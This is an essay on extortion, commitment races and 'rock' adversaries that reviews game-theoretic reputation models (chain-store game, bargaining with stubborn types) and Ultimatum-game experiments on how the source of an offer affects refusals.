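
Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in, with an exception for natural boulders. But targets fairly often can't estimate an adversary's payoffs, and the rule gives them little help in those cases.

The rule also assumes that the demand is final. Suppose a target rejects a 9–1 split in the Ultimatum game and the proposer can then offer 5–5. Samin points out that a proposer who gets $9 half the time and $5 the other half averages $7, so he loses nothing by opening with an outrageous demand. Samin suggests always rejecting the first offer from someone who might make another, explaining this policy, and applying the probability only to the last offer. That is sensible when people can talk, but someone facing a machine with a countdown may not know whether there will be another offer.

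Even when she has all the numbers, she does worse against a true rock by following the rule. In Samin's game, she would lose 1 per rock if she always swerved, but she loses about 4 on average if she swerves 97% of the time. The extra loss of 3 is worthwhile only if the rule discourages somebody. It can't discourage a blind committer, so the 3% of cases in which she refuses to swerve are simply mistakes.

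### Why threateners may ignore targets too

Both ways of dealing with rocks assume that the people who might become rocks take the target's policy into account. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, questions this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He considers a policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this policy solves the problem only if nearly everyone capable of high-stakes bargaining adopts it, or if the adversary chooses whatever policy is best for him given the target's.

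If the target chose her best response to the adversary's policy, she would yield to every adversary who had committed without regard to her predicted response. To hold firm, she has to ignore his policy, and he has the same reason to ignore hers. If both do so, neither will yield, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels. If the target should hold firm because the adversary will be sensible, one can't assume that he won't make the same argument about her.

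Yudkowsky replied to a similar objection that well-designed agents don't reward anyone for trying to be one step cleverer or more stubborn. He argued that an opponent who tries this won't change the agents' behavior, however stubborn he is, and will end up worse off. The objector accepted this but pointed out that the target also ends up worse off, because she loses her share. He asked why we should expect most very intelligent agents to settle on Yudkowsky's attitude, when an agent that starts out believing that others will adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn.

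DiGiovanni doesn't think two agents escape the problem by following the same decision theory, because they might still model the situation differently or start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. If each declines to let the other's demand influence its own, they are again playing simultaneous Chicken, and each goes straight to the extent that it expects the other to swerve. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem since 2009, said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's verdict on one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he hadn't derived one from first principles and had only described properties he thought a solution must have.

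Rocks may still be uncommon. DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common, because more kinds of agent accept them and an unfair demand risks a fight. But in Samin's game, becoming a rock is worthwhile once about 5% of drivers always swerve, if the rest follow his rule and swerve 97% of the time. A rock gets 5 from each driver who always swerves and an average of 1.85 from each of the others, compared with the 2 he could have got from anyone by tossing a coin.

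The others can make up for this by swerving less. If half of all drivers always swerve, the other half have to swerve less than about 94% of the time. Each of them then hits about three more rocks in every hundred. Everyone on the road benefits, including the drivers who always swerve, so it isn't obvious why any one driver should volunteer to swerve less.

Targets can also choose not to observe an adversary's commitment. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold, since throwing out one's steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver can't see it. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to remove the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because the driver who puts one on has decided to act on what she already believes and hopes the other driver will notice and give way. A blindfold also doesn't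 remove rocks that were already on the road, and it prevents her from seeing them.

### This target and targets in general

Like the webcam fraudster sending his emails, someone may become a rock because of how he expects people in general to respond. It would have taken widespread refusal, not just one target's, to stop him.

Soares describes a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players that helps show why this matters. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A follower of LDT normally defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, since the rock can't respond. But suppose 10% of the players she might meet are such rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. She should then cooperate with the rock, because most players she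 might meet will cooperate with her only if she cooperates with rocks.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose 10% of adversaries are rocks that threaten everybody, while the other 90% threaten only people who would yield to a rock. The demand is 20 and the harm is 100. A target who yields to rocks loses 20 to every adversary, while one who refuses suffers harm of 100 from one adversary in ten, or 10 on average. She should therefore refuse even an adversary she knows is a rock. In the earlier calculations a mistaken refusal was always a loss, because the target's treatment of blind committers had no effect on anyone else. Here it affects whether others threaten her, so she needs to know both an adversary's type and which other adversaries' threats depend on how she treats that type.

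Soares thinks an LDT agent would give in to someone mad enough to carry out useless threats only if doing so gave nobody else she might plausibly meet a reason to damage their own mind and hide the evidence. He expects that others in the real world would do this, so he thinks she should refuse, but he presents this expectation as a guess.

Samin goes further and says that followers of LDT would hold firm against a man-made boulder even if its maker had never thought about them in particular and had only expected some agents to swerve. This seems too strong. Suppose a man rolls boulders down a road used by 1,000 drivers, and will continue as long as at least 50 of them swerve. If all 1,000 make the decision by the same procedure, each of them is in effect deciding for everyone, and they should hold firm. If 999 of them swerve out of habit and one is a follower of LDT, her refusal still leaves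 999 who swerve, so the man keeps rolling boulders and she dies. Whether she should hold firm depends on how many other targets' decisions vary with hers, which Samin's rule leaves out.

An adversary may also attack targets that can't respond in order to influence those that can. Yudkowsky added a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Nuke, which costs both players 100 if either chooses it. An extortionist can then defect and threaten to nuke anyone who doesn't cooperate. Yudkowsky argued that nobody would have a reason to nuke a rock that always defects, so a rational agent should be at least as unresponsive to this threat as a rock is. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) replies that an extortionist might deliberately nuke the occasional rock to show his other victims that acting like one won't save them.

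Someone responding to this question worked through an example in which both players get 10 if both cooperate, while a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2 and the defector gets 15. Some share *x* of opponents are "natural" extortionists, who became that way through an odd process of evolution or learning. The rest can predict the target perfectly, and will turn themselves into extortionists and hide the evidence if they would gain by it. If the target always yields, they all become extortionists and she gets 2 each time. If she never yields, only the natural extortionists remain. She gets −100 against them and 10 against everyone else, for an average of −100*x* + 10(1 − *x*). Refusing is better if *x* is below about 7.3%, and the respondent didn't expect natural extortionists to be that common.

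Samin's rule does much better in this example. An extortionist gets 15 if she yields and loses 100 if she doesn't, while ordinary cooperation gets him 10, so she can make extortion worse than cooperating by yielding just under 96% of the time. She loses only about 2.4 on average to each natural extortionist, and her policy beats always yielding as long as they make up less than about 64% of her opponents. If we can trust the payoffs and the predictions, she hardly needs to know where her adversary came from.

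Nuking rocks also hurts the extortionist. Another respondent suggested he would do better to extort the vulnerable and cooperate with anyone who can't be extorted but will cooperate in return. In the example, nuking such a person lowers his payoff by 110 compared with cooperating, while each victim who keeps giving in raises it by only 5. To offset that loss, each nuking has to keep at least 22 victims from learning to refuse. This might be realistic for someone with thousands of victims and a large audience, but it is hopeless for someone who meets people one at a time in private.

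### Boulders, animals and agents that committed early

We can compare the two approaches by applying them to a driver who sees something coming towards her:

| What is coming | If she judges by origin | If she yields with a set probability |
|---|---|---|
| A natural boulder | She swerves, since nobody sent it. | She needs an exception, because a boulder has no payoffs. |
| A boulder that someone rolled to make her swerve | She holds firm, if she can tell that someone rolled it. | She swerves just rarely enough that rolling boulders doesn't pay. |
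| A charging animal | She swerves, unless someone trained it to charge. | She could estimate its payoffs, but refusing would teach it nothing. |
| An agent that became a rock before it could learn that targets yield to rocks | It depends on why the agent committed. | She treats it like any other rock, and her refusals may be wasted. |

The symmetry objection applies fully to the person who rolled the second boulder, since nothing in his situation or the driver's determines which of them should adapt. The natural boulder is exempt because it has no policy and can't refuse to consider the driver's policy.

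The bull is a less clear case. It doesn't predict what drivers do, but its ancestors may have charged because others got out of the way, so its behaviour may depend on how targets responded over many generations. Soares suspects that some agents would claim evolution made them dangerous because that seems to excuse them. But when the driver can see that it really is a bull, she should swerve, because swerving won't noticeably affect how bulls evolve.

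The agent that committed early was a problem for a solution to commitment races posted on LessWrong in April 2025. The post argued that these races involve no real time pressure, because each side can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits to a fair share before examining what the other has committed to. Nobody gains from making a threat, because the other side has already committed to not backing down by the time it sees the threat.

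The post also described penalties that would keep the losses from small disagreements small. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%. Together they lose 6% of the pie because their claims overlapped by 2%, which is wasteful but far less destructive than a war.

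A few days later the author found what might be a fatal flaw. One side could add an exception to its commitment: it will yield to a rock that committed before realising the exception would exist. This avoids pointless fights with such rocks, and it shouldn't encourage anyone else to become a rock, because it excludes everyone it influenced. But if agents adopt this exception, becoming a rock is a winning strategy for anyone who doesn't yet know that it is. The author had given the original solution a 75% chance of working, but now wrote that commitment races might still be a serious problem.

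The exception is hard to fault in principle, because it lets the target yield only to adversaries whose commitment didn't depend on her response. But it is hard to apply. An agent that never considered how targets treat rocks is a blind committer. An agent that suspected that targets yield to rocks, and made sure not to find out before committing, has gambled that they do. Both can truthfully say that they didn't know. If targets accept ignorance as an excuse, adversaries, like the man who broke his radio, have a reason to stay ignorant.

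The commenter who wanted to judge rocks by their origin thought that refusal would still influence such an agent. The author doubted this at first, since a simple agent can't predict a much more complicated one's decisions in detail, but came to think it might not need to. Even a complicated agent's decisions might be built from simpler patterns, some of which a simple agent can imagine. For example, a child who has never heard of decision theory can guess that drivers swerve for boulders. If she rolls a boulder only because she expects drivers to swerve, her decision is responsive, even though her guess is crude and she never thought about any particular driver.

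### Kokotajlo's exploitation classifier

In a later discussion of his post, Kokotajlo suggested that perhaps no simple decision theory handles these cases well, and that we might do better to add a safeguard to an ordinary one. His example is an agent that maximises expected utility but also has a classifier for whether, in an imagined situation, it would be letting someone exploit it. The agent avoids any action that the classifier flags strongly enough. Alternatively, it could treat exploitation as an extremely bad outcome and weigh it against other outcomes.

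This would let the agent swerve for a boulder and hold firm against a boulder-roller without first solving decision theory. But Kokotajlo recognises that an adversary might find exploitative demands that the classifier passes. This is a worse form of the tested disguise problem from the previous section, because an adversary who can simulate the agent can test as many disguises as he likes. Kokotajlo thinks an agent facing someone that powerful is probably in trouble anyway. He also suggests that the classifier could count a deal as exploitation whenever an adversary found it by searching a simulation of the agent. That helps only if the agent knows the adversary has a simulation.

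He would also let the agent revise its classifier as it learns, but only if it applied the current classifier to its own reasoning, so that nobody could talk it into dropping its defences. In the meantime, the agent could avoid thinking in detail about what particular adversaries might have committed to. This is meant to stop it from discovering a rock before it has decided how to treat rocks, and then yielding because the rock is already there.

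A critic replied that the constraint protects the agent only if potential exploiters respond sensibly to it. They may instead reason that compromising would weaken their bargaining power, and adopt their own constraint against being fair. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, because exploitation means the exploiter benefits, though the agent may still suffer a great deal. The critic accepted this but called it trivially true, since the hard part is avoiding the harm.

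Kokotajlo agreed that when enough adversaries have already committed to doing harm, resisting exploitation may not be worth the trouble. He remained fairly optimistic, partly because real agents, unlike his bullies and cowards, usually have inherited or learned defences. A bully who expects such defences has less reason to commit. He has more reason if he thinks they will make an exception for him, and a classifier that lets the agent swerve for natural boulders must make some exceptions.

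## Models of reputation in which strategists imitate the committed

A driver who swerves only for natural boulders has to estimate how likely the boulder in front of her is to be natural. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s, mostly using firms as examples. In their models, the adversary is either a commitment type, who follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs, or a strategist, who carries out threats only when doing so benefits him. The target starts with a prior probability that he is a commitment type and revises it by Bayes' rule as she watches what he does.

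### What one act reveals

Suppose a wholesaler threatens to cut off any shop that pays late. A shopkeeper thinks that 20% of wholesalers always do this as a rule. The rest would rather keep the customer, but do it a quarter of the time to frighten the others. She then sees this wholesaler cut off another shop. If μ is her prior and *q* is the probability that a strategist would have done the same, her new probability that he follows the rule is

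μ / (μ + (1 − μ)*q*).

With these numbers, the probability that he is a commitment type after one cut-off is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%. A second cut-off would raise it to 80%. If she ever saw him let a late payer off, it would fall to zero, because a commitment type never does that.

Now suppose strategists also cut off every late payer. Then *q* is 1 and the formula returns the prior. Even after watching him cut off fifty shops, she still thinks there is a 20% chance that he follows the rule, because his conduct is evidence only to the extent that strategists sometimes act differently.

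If strong and weak defenders all do nothing, a challenger learns nothing about which kind he faces. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes one solution for a defender who wants to be thought strong. He commits in advance to burn a little money if he turns out to be weak and none if he turns out to be strong, so that doing nothing becomes a sign of strength. This works only if he can't back out of burning the money when he is weak. An extortionist has no reason to adopt a rule that would expose him as a strategist, so his targets have to look for something that strategists don't copy.

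### The chain-store game

The standard model of imitation comes from a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain owner has shops in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If she does, he can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The price war is his threat, and a rival gives in to it by staying out.

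A price war in the last town can't frighten anybody else, so the owner shares the market there and the rival opens her shop. The rival in the second-last town can work out that a war against her wouldn't affect the last town, so she opens too. By the same reasoning, every rival opens a shop and the owner never fights. Selten found this implausible, because rivals who had seen several price wars would surely hesitate.

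Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by assuming a small chance that the owner prefers fighting to sharing. They call such an owner strong, and he always fights. An ordinary, or weak, owner gets *a* (more than 1) when a rival stays out, 0 when he shares and −1 when he fights. A rival gets 0 if she stays out, *b* (between 0 and 1) if he shares and *b* − 1 if he fights.

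If a weak owner shares once, everyone learns that he is weak and every later rival opens a shop. When many towns remain, this would cost him far more than a price war, so he fights as a strong owner would. Rivals foresee this and stay out. If *b* is 1/2, a rival with *n* towns left, including her own, stays out when she thinks the chance that the owner is strong is above (1/2)^*n*. A one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

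A strategic owner becomes less likely to imitate a committed one as the last town approaches. The table uses Kreps and Wilson's formula and their example prior of 10%. Each row assumes that rivals still see a 10% chance that the owner is committed when the owner reaches that town, and that the rival there opens a shop anyway.

| Towns left | Chance that a weak owner fights | Belief that he is strong after a fight |
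|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 78% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

Rivals learn nothing about the owner from a price war in an early town, but one in the last town would prove that he was strong. A target therefore learns most from an adversary's actions when the adversary has little left to gain from a reputation. If a landlord evicts a late payer the week before he sells his last building, he probably isn't doing it to impress other tenants.

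In this example, the first rival to open a shop does so when three towns are left. She faces a price war 40% of the time, because the owner has a 10% chance of being strong and a strong owner always fights, while a weak one fights a third of the time.

A target who privately discovers that her adversary is a strategist still can't safely refuse. Kreps and Wilson report Paul Milgrom's observation that the owner may fight even if every rival knows he is weak, as long as the rivals aren't sure that the others know. He fights the one who has found him out in order to keep the rest away.

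This also complicates the question of whether the owner is responsive. Like the webcam fraudster, he responds to targets in general. In an early town, he would fight even if he had predicted that this particular rival would open a shop, but not if he expected every later rival to open one regardless.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results in the same journal issue. In their model, fighting always costs the owner money, but rivals believe there is a small chance that he mechanically follows a rule, either always fighting or always sharing. The chance that he always shares makes an early challenge more likely, because a rival with poor alternatives may want to test him.

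They also calculate how many rivals will ever challenge an owner who always fights. Suppose a new shop is worth 1 to a rival if the owner shares and 0 if he fights, and every rival could earn at least 0.75 by doing something else. A rival opens a shop only if she thinks a price war is less than 25% likely, so each war at least quadruples the probability that the owner follows the rule of always fighting. If that probability starts at about one in a thousand, at most 4 rivals challenge him, however many towns there are. The limit rises to 9 if it starts at one in a million and 14 if it starts at one in a billion.

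### Threats from strategists and commitment types in equal numbers

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) compresses this kind of game into a single round and allows three different threats. In its example, 60% of adversaries are strategists. The other 40% are split equally among three commitment types, each of which always makes its own threat. A strategist gets 2 if he makes no threat, 4 if he makes one and the target gives in, and 1 if he makes one and she refuses. The target gains 1 by refusing a strategist, loses 1 by refusing a commitment type, and gets 0 by making the right concession.

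The game has a single equilibrium, in which strategists threaten two-thirds of the time and use each of the three threats equally often. The probability that an adversary is a strategist who makes a given threat is therefore 0.6 × 2/9, or 2/15. The matching commitment type also makes up 2/15 of all adversaries, so a target who receives the threat thinks it equally likely to have come from either. She refuses two-thirds of threats, so a strategist averages 2 from threatening, the same as he gets from leaving her alone.

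Out of every six threats, then, three come from strategists and three from commitment types. She refuses four and gives in to two. Since she can't tell strategists from commitment types, on average two of her four refusals go to commitment types and one of her two concessions goes to a strategist, so half of her responses are mistakes.

The split is even only because she gains as much by refusing a strategist as she loses by refusing a commitment type. If she lost 9 instead of 1 by refusing a commitment type, and more than 90% of adversaries were strategists, 90% of threats would come from strategists. In each case, strategists threaten just often enough to make her indifferent between refusing and giving in. If they threatened more often, she would always refuse. If they threatened less often, she would always give in, so more of them would threaten.

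Real adversaries may not have reached this equilibrium. Sahitaj and colleagues tested four standard learning algorithms on a version of the game with one commitment type. All four adjust their strategies based on how well each strategy has done, but only one, which also uses a prediction of how payoffs will change, could converge to the equilibrium. If a target's adversaries learn by trial and error, it could face many more or many fewer strategists than calculated.

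### News about the adversary's type

Targets may also learn about an adversary from sources he can't control, such as a former employee or a leaked memo. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add public news about the owner's type after each town in the chain-store game. If the owner is weak, the news will almost certainly expose him eventually, so he has less reason to accept losses to build a reputation.

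It may still be worth paying for. Let *v* be what the owner earns when a rival stays out, *x* what a price war costs him, and φ the belief at which a rival breaks even if weak owners always share. Let *D* measure how informative the news is, as the average amount by which one item lowers the log-odds that a weak owner is strong. Dilmé and Kolb show that a patient enough owner can still keep rivals out of the early towns of a long chain, however unlikely they think it is that he is strong, if

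*D* ≤ *v* ln(1/φ) / (*x* + *v*).

Suppose a price war costs him as much as he earns from one deterred rival, and a rival loses as much in a war as she gains in peace. The right side is then about 0.35. If the news follows a bell curve, this allows each item to be informative enough that someone starting at even odds can guess his type correctly about two times in three. So fairly good public information after every town doesn't necessarily stop a strategist from imitating a strong owner.

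A weak owner can't deter every rival by imitating a strong one if the news about him is clear enough or price wars are expensive enough. Beyond a certain cost of fighting, even an extremely patient owner can't deter everyone, and a rival who thinks he is very probably weak opens her shop in the first town no matter how long the chain is. Targets do better to rely on the news than on his conduct, because he can copy a strong owner's price wars but has no control over what the news reveals.

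### How much imitation is worth

The chain-store results depend on particular payoffs. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves a much more general result about a player who deals with a long series of others. His Stackelberg strategy is the non-random strategy he would choose if he could publicly commit to one. If the others assign any positive probability to his being a type that always plays it, then his average payoff in every equilibrium is at least a bound that approaches the payoff from a real public commitment as he becomes more patient.

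In symbols, let *a*\* be the Stackelberg strategy, BR(*a*\*) the others' best response to it, *u* his payoff in one round, and μ > 0 the prior probability of the type that always plays *a*\*. Let *V*(δ, μ) be a strategist's lowest average payoff in any equilibrium, where δ is his discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Then

lim inf *V*(δ, μ) ≥ *u*(*a*\*, BR(*a*\*)) as δ → 1.

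The proof rests on counting how often others can doubt him. Suppose targets start by giving a 1% chance to an adversary being a type that always carries out his threats, and they refuse only when they think he is no more than 50% likely to carry one out. Each time a target refuses and he does the harm, the probability at least doubles. After six refusals it is at least 64%, so nobody refuses again. If he gains 2 whenever a target gives in and loses 1 whenever he does the harm, then even if all six refusals come at the beginning, his average payoff is at least

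(1 − δ^6) × (−1) + δ^6 × 2.

This is about 0.59 if δ is 0.9, 1.82 if 0.99, and 1.98 if 0.999. The number of refusals he has to punish doesn't depend on how many targets he will meet, which is why it can be worthwhile for an adversary with thousands of targets to punish the first few harshly.

The result needs modifying when others can't see what the adversary would have done. A kidnapper might want a reputation for releasing hostages once their families pay, but if no family pays, he never gets to show that he would. Pei (2020) makes this point in *Trust and Betrayals* about a seller who can prove that her work is good only after someone has bought it. A reputation for carrying out threats doesn't have this problem, because when a target refuses, the adversary loses the payment but gets a chance to show that he carries out his threats.

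The guarantee can also fail when the target's best response depends on something only the adversary knows. Suppose a hacker always publishes stolen files if the victim doesn't pay, but the victim doesn't know whether he took her client list or old canteen menus. Even if she is sure he will publish, she doesn't know whether to pay. Pei (2021), in *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions*, shows that in cases like this, a commitment type that randomises even slightly can make imitation much less valuable, because the adversary's actions may also change what others believe about the hidden fact.

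### Two bargainers who may both be stubborn

In the models so far, only the adversary might be a commitment type. Kreps and Wilson also consider a rival who may be bound to open her shop whatever happens. If she and the owner meet repeatedly, they play a game of Chicken, each prolonging a costly fight. But if the owner faces a series of similar rivals who play only once, the first of them nearly always reveals her type truthfully, because she won't play again and so can't benefit from a reputation. Likewise, a target who expects to be threatened only once has much less reason than her adversary to pretend to be stubborn.

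In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two people dividing a sum of money. Either may be stubborn, which means demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. Strategists make the same demand and wait for the other side to give in.

Suppose they are dividing 100 and stubborn bargainers demand 60. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is stubborn, and each day of delay costs them 1% of whatever they eventually get. A strategist can give in today and get 40. Waiting another day costs him 1% of this, or 0.4, and he gains 20 if the other gives in. He is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in if the other side has a 2% chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium, each side gives in at exactly that rate. In general, if α₁ and α₂ are the shares they demand and *r*₂ is the second bargainer's cost of delay, the first gives in at the rate

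λ₁ = *r*₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Because only strategists ever give in, the longer someone holds out, the more likely it is that he is stubborn:

| Day | Chance that someone still holding out is stubborn | Disputes still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 35 | 20% | 25% |
| 80 | 50% | 4% |
| 115 | 100% | 1% |

By day 115 every strategist has given in. The 1% of disputes that remain are between two stubborn people, who never settle. Waiting reliably separates the stubborn from strategists, but it is slow. After 80 days of losses, each side still thinks the other is as likely to be a strategist as not.

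Pretending to be stubborn also costs each strategist 10 on average, even though most of the players are only pretending. A strategist expects the same amount whichever of these days he gives in on, so he can't expect more than the 40 he would get by giving in immediately. If the two had divided the money equally, each would have got 50. If just 1% of players were stubborn, strategists would still expect 40, but the longest disputes between them would take about 230 days.

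The bargainer with the weaker reputation sometimes gives in at the start. If he has only a 5% chance of being stubborn and his opponent has a 10% chance, he gives in immediately with probability 1 − 5/10, or 50%. If he doesn't, she raises her estimate of the chance that he is stubborn to 10%, and they continue as before. Her expected payoff as a strategist is now 50, while his remains 40.

A larger demand has a similar effect. Suppose both bargainers have a 10% chance of being stubborn, but he demands 80 and she demands 60. She would get only 20 by giving in, so she loses little by waiting, and his reputation for stubbornness builds slowly. In equilibrium he gives in on the first day about 68% of the time. His larger demand gains him nothing, since he still expects 40, but it raises her expected payoff from 40 to about 47.

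A strategist reveals that he isn't stubborn by doing anything a stubborn bargainer wouldn't, such as offering to accept 59. If the other side may still be stubborn and they can exchange offers quickly, he then gives in almost immediately. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) extends the model to someone bargaining with two others at the same time. If he gives in to one, the other learns that he isn't stubborn, and he immediately gives in to her too. A company that publicly pays one extortionist can expect any others still waiting to hold out for payment.

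Acharya and Grillo's *War with Crazy Types* (2015) considers international crises in which a leader may be crazy, and a sane one may feign madness to win concessions. Such pretense is probably harder to detect in a crisis than in the dispute over money, where each extra day does little harm and reveals a little. In a crisis, a government may have to choose between conceding and risking a war after seeing only a few of the leader's actions, all of which a sane leader could have copied.

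### When others can't quite see the commitment

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that even a tiny chance of misperceiving a commitment can remove the advantage of committing first.

Suppose an extortionist can pay 1 to install a device that automatically does 100 of harm to the target if she refuses to pay him 10. If the device goes off, it costs him another 5. Without it, nothing happens if she refuses. If she can always tell whether he has installed the device, he installs it, she pays, and he makes a profit of 9.

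Now suppose 1% of the time, she sees a device that isn't there or misses one that is. If he were certain to install it, she would pay even if she saw no device, because she would assume she had missed it. But then he could save 1 by leaving it out, so there is no equilibrium in which he is certain to install it. If neither of them randomises, the only equilibrium is that he never installs the device and she never pays, even when she thinks she sees one, because she assumes she is mistaken.

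Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that such games also have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players randomise, with an outcome close to the original one. In this example, he installs the device about 92% of the time. She always pays when she sees it, and pays about 90% of the time when she doesn't. His average profit is 8.98, just under the 9 he would make if she could see perfectly.

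Their reply seems more relevant to real threats. Bagwell's argument requires a target to be so sure of what her adversary has done that she ignores what she sees. Once she has real doubt, the device influences her again. But she also pays most of the adversaries who haven't installed one, because when nearly everybody has a device, not seeing one is weak evidence that it isn't there.

Limited observation is a bigger problem for a target who tries to deter adversaries by yielding with a set probability. Samin's driver swerves 97% of the time. She relies on other drivers knowing this number, because they profit from throwing out their steering wheels if she swerves more than about 97.1% of the time. Someone who has watched her in twenty encounters has a 54% chance of having seen her swerve every time. If he concludes that she always swerves, he will throw out his steering wheel.

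Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study this problem in general in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*. They prove that in most games where the players' interests aren't directly opposed, the best randomised commitment stops being best if others are even slightly uncertain about it. That commitment lies at the edge of the range that gets the desired response, so a small error in estimating it can change what others do. Muthukumar and Sahai suggest moving the commitment slightly inside that range. If the driver swerved only 90% of the time, the chance that an observer never saw her hold firm in twenty encounters would fall to 12%, but she would crash into 10% of rocks instead of 3%.

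### Whether a commitment type is a blind committer

The probability of a commitment type equals the probability of a blind committer only if the commitment type adopted its rule for reasons other than how targets would respond.

Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons why a firm might always fight. It could be a group of people whose joint decisions don't maximise anything in particular. It could be wrong about how rivals will react. It could be playing a larger game in which fighting makes sense, or it could have committed itself to aggression.

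The first of these may well be a blind committer. The last usually isn't, and neither is the man who turned himself into a rock. The firm with mistaken beliefs may be responsive too, since it may fight only because it wrongly predicts that fighting will keep rivals away. A firm playing a larger game could be either blind or responsive.

Watching these firms doesn't help to tell them apart if they all follow the same rule. Suppose the shopkeeper has watched the wholesaler cut off two late payers and now thinks there is an 80% chance that he follows a fixed rule. If half of the wholesalers with this rule adopted it because shops usually give in, the chance that he is a blind committer is only 40%. That is up from 10% before she saw anything, because she has ruled out many strategists, but blind committers will still make up half of the rule-followers whatever she sees him do to late payers.

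As with rocks, she would have to look at where the rule came from. If he inherited it from a grandfather who hated debt, it probably wasn't responsive, though he may have kept it because it works.

Another weakness is that the models' results depend on the prior. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an economist could get almost any result by choosing the right small initial uncertainty, and warn that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." Their owner is feared because rivals think he may be someone who always fights. If they thought instead that he might be someone who always shares, he would gain nothing by starting a price war. A target can use the models to revise her beliefs about commitment types, but she has to get her initial beliefs from somewhere else.

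In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei cites two attempts to derive commitment types from strategic choices. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) show that players who maximise their own payoffs can produce the fixed behaviour that modellers usually assume. Caruana and Einav (2008) derive commitment from the cost of changing course. A player who takes up a position because he expects others to adapt to it may later find it too costly to abandon, and he then looks the same as a player who would have held it however others responded.

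Pei's own model has no commitment types. All sellers are tempted to cheat their customers, and differ only in how much it costs them to do good work. He finds that customers' uncertainty about this cost can still make a reputation valuable, but even the seller whom the others imitate needs a reason to behave well. In the equilibria he constructs, a seller who cheats can rebuild her reputation, whereas the owner in the chain-store game loses his for good the first time he shares a market.

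If adversaries resemble these sellers, they would all rather not carry out their threats, though some mind less than others. A target who sees one of them relent shouldn't conclude that he will always relent. She may also be wrong to suppose that any of them are blind committers. Milgrom and Roberts point out that if the chain has infinitely many towns, there is an equilibrium in which the owner's threats are credible even though everyone knows he is a strategist. So even if every refusal has led to harm, as it would if all the target's adversaries were blind committers, it could be that none of them are.

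## Laboratory experiments on intent, chance and stubborn opponents

The models of reputation assume that targets revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and care only about their own payoffs. Experimenters have tested both assumptions on people playing for small amounts of real money. Unlike ordinary targets, experimenters know whether the source of a demand could have been responding to a prediction, because they decide whether the demand comes from a person, a machine or a random draw.

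### Offers from people and from chance

Most of the evidence on intent comes from the Ultimatum game. The responder is in much the same position as a target, because refusing a bad split leaves both players with nothing. A habit of refusing bad splits can benefit the responder if proposers foresee it and offer more, but it can't affect an offer that nobody chose.

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked responders to state in advance the smallest share of $10 they would accept. Their minimum averaged about $2.90 if the other player chose the split and would keep the rest, about $2.10 if an outsider with no stake chose it, and about $1.20 if a random device did.

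These differences are in the right direction if refusals should depend on how responsive the source of the offer is. The other player can foresee a refusal and loses money if it happens. The outsider can foresee it too but has less reason to avoid it, and the random device can't foresee anything. Even so, people who turned down a dollar from a random device gave up money and deterred nobody. They knew where the offer came from, so they didn't refuse by mistake, and they seem to have disliked the unequal split itself.

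*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey and colleagues, 2003) compared how participants responded to offers from people and from a computer. Nineteen participants each responded to ten splits of $10 from human partners and ten from the computer. They refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they believed a person had made them. The experimenters had fixed the "human" offers beforehand, so participants were reacting only to what they had been told about the source. An extortionist could presumably exploit this by claiming that a computer had generated the demand.

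The same pattern holds for kindness. In an experiment that Falk and Fischbacher describe in *A theory of reciprocity*, people returned both good and bad treatment, but less strongly when chance had determined how the other player treated them. Even then, most people reciprocated to some extent.

In all these experiments, the experimenter told participants who or what had made the offer. The results suggest that people would use information about a demand's origin if they had it, but not that they could work out the origin themselves.

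### What else the proposer could have offered

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used only human proposers and varied their options instead. Ninety people played in pairs, dividing ten points worth a few dollars. The proposer could always offer 8–2, keeping eight points for herself, but her only alternative differed from game to game. Responders said in advance whether they would refuse 8–2.

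| Proposer's alternative to 8–2 | Responders who refused 8–2 | What a known refuser would get |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% | 5 |
| 2–8 | 27% | 8 |
| None | 18% | 0 |
| 10–0 | 9% | 0 |

We calculated the last column ourselves, assuming that the proposer knows the responder will refuse 8–2 but accept the alternative, and that she chooses whatever is best for herself. A responder who accepts 8–2 gets 2.

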